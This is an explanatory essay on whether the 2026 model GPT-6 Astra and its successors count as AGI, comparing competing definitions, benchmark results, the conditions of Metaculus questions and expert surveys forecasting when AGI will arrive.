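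On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting voluntary slowdowns. He was writing about whether laboratories can align and monitor their models, which someone who believes that AGI has arrived has more reason to worry about. The essay therefore doesn't support The Next Web's interpretation that OpenAI was less sure than Huang that AGI had arrived.

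### The case that human-level AI is already here

The most careful argument for "yes" came out seven months before Astra. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) write that "the evidence is clear". The four authors work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they conclude that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are now generally intelligent.

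They assume that people have general intelligence, and that it comes in degrees. This answers several standard objections, such as that models make mistakes and that no model can do everything, because both are also true of people. If we excuse these limitations in a person, a fair comparison has to excuse them in a machine or explain why the machine's are worse.

Some of the models' gaps are probably worse than people's. An adult who can't speak Finnish could learn it, while a model that forgets each day's corrections may make the same error next month. People's failures also tend to be predictable. An employer can guess from an interview what a new accountant will find hard, but it is harder to guess what a model will get wrong. These differences don't refute Chen and colleagues, but they mean that "people make mistakes too" is an incomplete answer.

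They reply most sharply to critics who keep predicting that AI will fail at whatever comes next, calling this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism" rather than a scientific theory. The charge is fair against anyone who replaces each failed prediction with a new one, but not against a critic who sticks to a single prediction. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, made a prediction that one well-chosen task could settle when he told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which Astra fails.

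Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, and he still thinks so. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains access to everything else, because people can put almost any request into words. A model can now also use other programs for tasks it does poorly. On this view, Astra is a better AGI than its predecessors, and Brockman dated AGI's arrival several years too late.

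Astra's use of computers is good evidence of generality. For years, developers had to write a separate connector for each program they wanted a model to operate, and many programs had no way to connect. Astra works from the screen, as a person does, so in principle it can use any program a person can. Fried reports that it can lay out a circuit board, build a 3D city scene and draft a tax return from a wage statement. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

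The mathematical results are even stronger, at least as evidence of performance. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra then helped lower it to 186 and improved a term in a bound on unusually large prime gaps that had stood for over 80 years.

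Still, a proof is evidence only of mathematical ability. A system could be the best mathematician in the world and be unable to run a small office, so before calling it general we would also need evidence that it can do that kind of work.

### The AGI Society's audit

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research society with its own AGI conference and journal, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. It noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It also said that no generally accepted test exists, so it collected many, ranging from Turing's imitation game to benchmarks for playing Atari games, controlling robots and driving cars.

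For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the society found only what it called "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier OpenAI models. The other rows below give verdicts on the same question, based on evidence published by November 2026. The society did not make those verdicts.

| Proposed test | Is there evidence about Astra itself? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | No, only about earlier models | GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 while posing as a teenager |
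| Lovelace test | No, only about earlier models | The result depends on what counts as explaining an output |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Nilsson's employment test | Some | Astra completed 20.8% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which has no physical jobs |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Some | Astra formalized the Navier–Stokes proof, but no panel has ruled |
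| The ten human cognitive abilities | No | Hendrycks and colleagues list scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| Coffee test | None known | It needs a robot |
| Robot college student | None known | It needs a robot and several years |

Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. The imitation game takes five minutes per conversation, and Astra would probably pass with a similar prompt, but it would be better to check. The student test would last years, so the developer will replace the model before the test ends. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about ten weeks after the first Astra. Testers would have to decide whether a new version counts as the same student.

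The society's most useful point is that a more capable internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only formalized and checked it. The proof therefore shows what OpenAI's best system can do, but not that Astra could have found it, and Brockman and Huang's claim was about Astra.

To qualify as AGI, a single system has to be general, so the best results of different systems can't be combined. Waymo's cars can drive, AlphaFold can predict the shapes of proteins, and Stockfish can beat anyone at chess, but nobody would call the three together a general intelligence. The same mistake is easier to miss when the systems are all chatbots. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level academic questions, Astra scored 57.2%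 and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Taking the higher score on each test gives 97.6% and 65.0%, a pair that neither model achieved.

But if a model can hand a chess position to Stockfish and report the answer, its users have a system that plays superb chess, and it hardly matters to them which part chose the move. Agüera y Arcas counts such help in a model's favor, which seems reasonable when the parts work together and the model uses each one at the right time. Astra's users had no access to OpenAI's internal model, however, so this argument doesn't make the Navier–Stokes proof evidence about Astra.

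### Can the newest models do what Astra couldn't?

**Office work.** Earlier in 2026, Brockman described the AGI he expected as "still going to be jagged" but able to do almost any intellectual task on a computer, according to StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. That description is more specific than anything he said at the launch, and Astra's results don't meet it. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests office automation, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests long professional tasks. On OpenAI's internal tasks, it scored 50.0% in design and 40.9% in data science.

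OpenAI's tables give no human scores, so these figures should be read with care. The 41.4% on AutomationBench would be impressive if a typical office worker would get 35%, for example. Scores have also risen steeply, from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol about two months earlier. TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials also left out GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark for economically valuable work. That omission is more awkward, because the company's charter defines AGI by such work.

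This weakness is shrinking quickly in newer models but remains. Claude Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects as Astra, but in November neither it nor GPT-6.2 Astra met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

**Learning after training.** Musser reports the objection that current models can't keep learning after training. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman answers that it doesn't matter whether a system stores its memories in the model's weights or in a file of notes, as long as it adapts to the person using it. He thinks that simply writing things down has gone "unreasonably far".

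OpenAI has built on this idea. In Codex, its coding tool, Astra can keep notes when its context fills up and search its earlier contexts for anything the notes left out. In one test, Astra found all the items hidden in texts of up to 512,000 tokens (pieces of words), and 96.3% of those in texts up to twice that length. That result shows excellent recall, but it doesn't show that Astra gets better at a job with experience.

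Brockman said that OpenAI's staff had spent the year painstakingly writing instructions to teach its models the right way to do things at the company. A number of these now make Astra's results worse, he said, because the model finds better ways by itself. That is a real sign of generality, but it also shows a weakness of using notes as memory, because instructions that one model needed can make the next perform worse, whereas an experienced employee would know which old rules to ignore.

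No known published test shows GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 getting steadily better at a job over months, with or without notes. This is probably the most important ability that nobody has demonstrated in any of the three.

**Creativity.** Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. His account may well be true of his own work, but it is hard to reconcile with the results on prime numbers, which no mathematician had managed. Fable 5.2 and the related model Mythos 5.2 have since solved two open problems about black holes.

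Goertzel could reply that the spark lies in posing the problem, as in Hassabis's relativity test. That version of the objection is consistent with the evidence so far, but it is much narrower than the original. It would also exclude most people, who never pose a problem that any mathematician wants to solve.

**Efficient learning.** Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system wouldn't have to read the entire internet. He told Musser it would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet learn and reason much better. No current model fits that description. OpenAI's largest training run so far, for Astra, used more than 100,000 processors.

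But people aren't either, by Bach's own description, so he is asking for something better than human intelligence. The more damaging objection is a weaker one, that models need far more data than people to learn. A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the number of words a model reads, and on Chollet's definition all that reading counts against the model. Once trained, Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people did. That makes it an efficient learner if its training is more like evolution, which gave people a head start too, but not if the training counts as practice.

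**Reliability.** GPT-6.2 Astra is clearly more reliable than the first Astra on the simple questions of Humanity's First Exam. Fable 5.2 is less reliable than either, although it completed far more freelance projects than the first Astra. The newest models have different weaknesses, and none leads in every area.

### The newest models under each definition

The table covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 as of November 2026. The differences between the models are too small to change these verdicts.

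| Definition | Do they qualify? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas's | Yes | They can attempt almost anything a user can put into words |
| Chen and colleagues' | Yes | The four authors were already satisfied in February, with weaker models |
| OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans" | Arguably | The phrase doesn't state which humans, or smarter at what |
| Competent AGI on the Levels scale | Arguably | GDPval suggests that they match skilled workers on most tasks, and the freelance projects suggest that they don't |
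| Legg's minimal AGI | Close | It depends on whether notes can replace ordinary memory |
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown | The best of them completes fewer than half of the freelance projects, and none does physical work |
| ARC Prize's | Not shown | They learn small games efficiently, but the definition covers any skill a person can learn |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | No published score | Long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero |
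| Hassabis's usage | No | They still have weak spots, and they have solved problems rather than invented a field |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Not shown | They would have to beat Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and manage tasks lasting weeks |

GPT-4 failed outright to meet most of these definitions, but for the models of 2026, many of the entries are "arguably" or "not shown". Better tests could change several of these to a yes or a no without any change in the models.

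### Which disputes are about facts, and which about the word?

If both sides had watched a complete record of everything a model did for a year and still disagreed about whether it was AGI, their dispute would be about what the term means.

Agüera y Arcas and Bach would still disagree. They seem to accept the same facts about how models learn and what they can do, but Agüera y Arcas cares about the range of requests a system can handle, and Bach cares about how much text it needed for training. Brockman and Agüera y Arcas both think AGI is here, but they would still date its arrival several years apart.

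The dispute over Marcus's standards is also partly about what "AGI" means. Forrester accuses him of helping to write a definition based on ten cognitive abilities and then switching to his ten-task bet, which includes tasks that look more like superintelligence. A reader commenting on Marcus and Brundage's post made a similar complaint about the three tasks that require prize-winning work. The complaint is fair for those three tasks, but it doesn't help Huang's case, because Astra has no published score on the ten abilities either.

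In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus replies to Chen and colleagues that benchmarks test particular abilities under controlled conditions, so a high score needn't carry over to anything else. A year of records from ordinary workplaces would show whether it does, and Epoch's trial is a small start. Marcus also accuses his opponents of confusing ever better approximations of intelligence with intelligence itself. No record of behavior could settle that dispute, because a perfect approximation would behave exactly as real intelligence does.

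Walsh's claim is a factual one, and it may be right. He was talking about cognitive abilities, so fetching a cup wouldn't count, but counting the mugs in a picture would. The best models get a few such questions wrong on a single try, but these failures are now rare enough that he would have to look for one.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that, on the public evidence, Astra hasn't achieved AGI, because no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge it by. But the lack of a stable definition would only mean that nobody can show whether Astra is AGI. Anyone who chooses a definition can check Astra against it, and several of the definitions above give a clear answer.

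*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post replying to Chen and colleagues, points out a smaller mistake that explains some of the confusion. Chen and colleagues argue that current systems have general intelligence, then start calling this AGI. They acknowledge that general intelligence can come in degrees, so a model might have a good deal of it. But in OpenAI's charter, AGI is a threshold, and crossing it has consequences for the company's promises. A person could accept everything in the *Nature* comment about what the models can do and still deny that any of them has crossed that threshold.

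## How much do forecasts of AGI depend on the definition?

A different definition can move a forecast of AGI by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but put the same chance for every occupation at 2116. Forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to about 2050. Definitions explain only part of that range, since one of the earliest forecasts uses one of the strictest definitions.

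### Why a forecast needs a resolution rule

The investor Nathan Benaich ends the nine predictions in his yearly State of AI Report, October 2026 edition, with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), notes that the report doesn't define AGI. Benaich usually grades his predictions carefully. He marked two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and he judged predictions with several parts on every part, not just the easiest.

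Whether the forecast "AGI 2027" comes true depends on how AGI is defined. By Agüera y Arcas's definition, AGI arrived years ago, so the forecast is trivially right if it means that AGI will exist by 2027 and wrong if it means that AGI will first arrive that year. If the definition in OpenAI's charter includes physical work, the forecast could fail no matter how good models become at desk work.

A resolution rule avoids this by stating in advance what has to happen for a forecast to come true and who decides whether it has. But people then forecast the rule's conditions, which may not match what readers think of as AGI.

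### The conditions of Metaculus's two questions

People often quote two long-running questions on the forecasting site Metaculus as forecasts of AGI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020) set four conditions for a "weakly general" system. *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Metaculus, 2020) set four harder ones seven months later. Both require a single "unified" system to meet all four conditions. It must be able to explain its answer to an exam question, for example, or describe what it is doing during a physical task, so a developer can't bundle four specialized programs.

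The last column is a reading of the public evidence as of late 2026, not a ruling by Metaculus.

| Question | Condition | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Disputed |
| Weakly general | Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Yes |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages | Yes |
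| Weakly general | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play | No qualifying run known |
| General | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No qualifying test known |
| General | Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent | No demonstration known |
| General | Average at least 90% on a set of exam questions across many academic subjects | Yes |
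| General | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, on the first attempt | Probably within reach, but no recent score known |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". The system has to work out what "it" refers to, which takes some knowledge of trophies and suitcases.

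The wording of the forecasting questions has also changed. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a prediction-market copy of the second question, requires at least 75% in every exam subject as well as the 90% average. By February 2026, the version in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* required only the average. Under the older wording, a model that averaged 95% but scored 74% in one subject would have failed, even if a few faulty exam questions caused the low score.

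The general AI question can resolve in three ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all four conditions, the developers can state confidently and credibly that their system could meet them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. Greg Brockman's remark that "we're there" doesn't satisfy the second option, because he said nothing about the four conditions.

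### How one condition can hold back the answer

When a question requires four conditions, its answer is the date when the last one is met. Suppose each has an 80% chance of being met by the end of 2030. If they are independent, the chance that all four are met by then is only 41% (0.8⁴), so the median date falls after 2030 even though each condition on its own will probably be met by then. If the same progress would meet all four at once, the chance stays near 80%.

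The "weakly general" question may now depend on one Atari game from the 1980s, *Montezuma's Revenge*. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a February 2026 tally in which Ethan Mollick credited GPT-3 with the Winograd condition, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, leaving only the game. The models of 2026 can learn unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than people need, so they may well be able to pass this test too. But somebody has to run it under the stated limits, and a developer probably gains more from a score on a current benchmark.

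*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes an early attempt with Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser. It concludes that Operator met the condition's original intention but struggled with the exact challenge. That might be enough for a forecaster who cares about AI's abilities, but it isn't enough for one predicting how the question will resolve. On Manifold's separate market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because of the Atari game and the "unified system" requirement.

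Mollick's tally may also be too generous about the Turing test. The Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest, last took place in 2019, a few months before the Metaculus question opened. The question requires only a test of that type, so a machine doesn't have to win the prize itself. But without the contest there are no official judges, so Metaculus has to decide whether another experiment is close enough.

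Its administrators inferred the standard from transcripts of past contests, in which judges asked chatbots Winograd questions. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in short chats that were mostly small talk. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) had predicted that the Turing test would be the hardest of the four conditions to meet because it is the only one in which judges try to expose the machine. That prediction looks more accurate than Mollick's tally suggests.

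Another version of the SAT condition allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, which outsiders can't check for most leading models.

The general AI question has a more substantial obstacle, which is assembling a model car. That is a real test of dexterity, and household robots still often fail at folding towels. But it is an odd bottleneck, because a system could do every desk job in the world and the question would stay open until somebody gave it a suitable robot and a kit. Some people think the conditions are too easy. Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the market's author wouldn't feel comfortable calling the system that met them AGI, but only seven people had traded on it.

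### How the Metaculus dates have moved

Each forecaster on Metaculus gives a range of probabilities, and the site combines them. The dates below are medians, so forecasters collectively thought the system was as likely to arrive before each date as after it. The first two dates come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

| When | Weakly general | General | Source |
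|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | Question not yet open | The Decoder |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | | The Decoder |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

Both questions were still open in July 2026, and neither is known to have resolved since.

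Between July 2023 and June 2026, Metaculus's forecast date for a weakly general system moved nearly two and a half years later, although AI improved enormously in that time. This is probably because AI met the easy conditions quickly and forecasters then had to guess when somebody would complete the remaining ones to Metaculus's satisfaction, not because they had become pessimistic about AI.

The forecast date for general AI then moved more than two years earlier between June and July 2026. No change to the rule is known from that month, so forecasters seem to have changed their minds about AI or robots. They were still very unsure in July, putting a quarter of the probability before late March 2028 and another quarter after October 2036.

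### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey invited about 18,500 people in October 2023, offered them $50 to take part and had a response rate of 15%.

The survey had two questions about when AI would outperform people at everything. The first, answered by 1,714 people, was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, answered by 774 people, was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Respondents were told in both cases to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility,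 not adoption".

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet the second date is 69 years after the first. Random variation in one survey can't explain the gap, because Grace and colleagues found gaps of more than 60 years in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey, which had 352 respondents, who gave full automation a 50% chance of happening within 122 years.

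Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they suggest several:

- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before the question about all occupations, people had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job likely to be among the last. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation seem further away.
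- People may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".
- Some may have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction.

The third suggestion is the old question of whether AGI needs a body, which respondents may have answered differently without noticing.

Even the form of the question made a large difference. Half the respondents gave the year in which a milestone would reach a stated probability, and half gave its probability by a stated year. For AI that could do every task, the first group's date for a 50% chance was 17 years away and the second group's was 34, although the definition was the same. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* combines the answers about tasks and occupations into a single median of 2073. This is reasonable if the two are phrasings of one question, but if people understood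 them differently, 2073 isn't a forecast for either milestone.

The survey also asked about 39 specific tasks, which are easier to check. Researchers gave even odds that AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by around 2050. Less than three years after the survey, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, and used GPT-6 Astra to check the proof. This is only one task, but its forecast now looks far too slow, which is a reason not to treat 2047 or 2116 as a current expert view.

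### The newest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published newer forecasts in November 2026 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

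| Who | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | A commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A system that meets the four "general AI" conditions | Median November 2030 |
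| AI Futures Project | "Superhuman AI Researcher": a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | "Top-Expert-Dominating AI": better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| State of AI Report | Not stated | 2027 |

LEAP's definition specifies several things that other definitions leave open. It compares AI with professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard can't rise as people get better tools, and it sets a cost limit. It is also very demanding, because an AI that falls short in even one occupation doesn't meet it.

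The 2050 date is the experts' median only if this kind of AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. That implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The experts' 75% date, under the same condition, was 2065, which implies about a 60% chance, so even odds fall somewhere between those years. Under the question's rules, AGI counts as real once more than half the panel votes that it exists.

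An earlier LEAP survey asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each of three scenarios for 2030. Expecting 25% of the panel to choose the fastest scenario isn't the same as giving it a 25% chance, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after an error over this distinction. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) also objected that even the slowest scenario described something close to AGI, so respondents who expected less progress had no good option.

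Definitions alone don't explain why LEAP's experts say 2050 while the AI Futures Project gives such high odds before 2028. The two groups also disagree about how fast AI will improve. The AI Futures Project's standard, beating the top experts at virtually everything, is harder to meet than LEAP's, beating the 90th percentile at 90% of tasks, yet the AI Futures Project expects AI to meet it decades sooner. LEAP's conditions about price, sale to customers and a panel vote could add a few years, but hardly twenty.

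They also answered at different times. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures forecasters, gave a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. By November, he and his colleagues all thought that it would probably arrive in 2027, though its definition hadn't changed. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, mostly because of AI.

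Forecasters' past errors give some reason to think LEAP's dates are too late. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. This is useful evidence about the next year or two, but a group that underestimated progress on benchmarks could still be right that the last few occupations will take decades.

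The AI Futures forecasts apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If laboratories do slow down and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, that won't show the forecast was wrong.

### Automated coders and other narrower milestones

Some forecasters now avoid the word AGI and predict narrower events. Forecasters in LEAP, for example, predict when self-driving cars will account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Company records could settle that question, but the answer would provide very little evidence about whether AI can do anything besides drive.

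The AI Futures Project's best-known milestone is the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for it from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The Automated Coder milestone is narrower than AGI but not much easier to observe, because it is defined by a choice that no company has to make. Forecasters therefore need a measurable substitute. They first used METR's time horizons, and Kokotajlo initially assumed that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years. In April he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A forecast can therefore change when the forecaster revises the substitute, even if the milestone stays the same.

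Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it's unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to measure uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI. They subtract 1 from the uplift to get the gain, then estimate how quickly the gain doubles. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and successive doublings of the gain take them to 2, 3 and 5 times as fast. This method still requires deciding how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide.

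People can measure the error in a specific prediction and learn from it, which they can't do with a forecast as vague as "AGI 2027". In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the numerical forecasts in their own scenario and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

These milestones don't require breadth. An AI could replace every programmer at OpenAI and still be unable to help a nurse. The AI Futures Project focuses on coding and research because it expects automated researchers to quickly build better AI, which would then do everything else. That expectation is a further forecast, and people disagree about it. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would speed up, and how this would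 affect society, under several hypothetical conditions.

Other forecasters define the milestone by its effect on the economy. One possible threshold is the first year in which world output exceeds 130% of its level in every previous year, and one Metaculus question uses the same threshold for world energy consumption. Comparing with every previous year, not just the last one, excludes recoveries such as 33% growth after a 25% fall, which would only return output to its earlier level.

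An economic milestone can be checked with ordinary statistics, without anyone having to list the tasks that make up general intelligence. But it depends on adoption as well as ability, so restrictive laws could delay it by years. A milestone based on energy use could also miss progress, because more efficient chips could let AI do far more work without using much more power. The statistics are also published late, so a government that waited for them would start preparing for AGI only after it had arrived.
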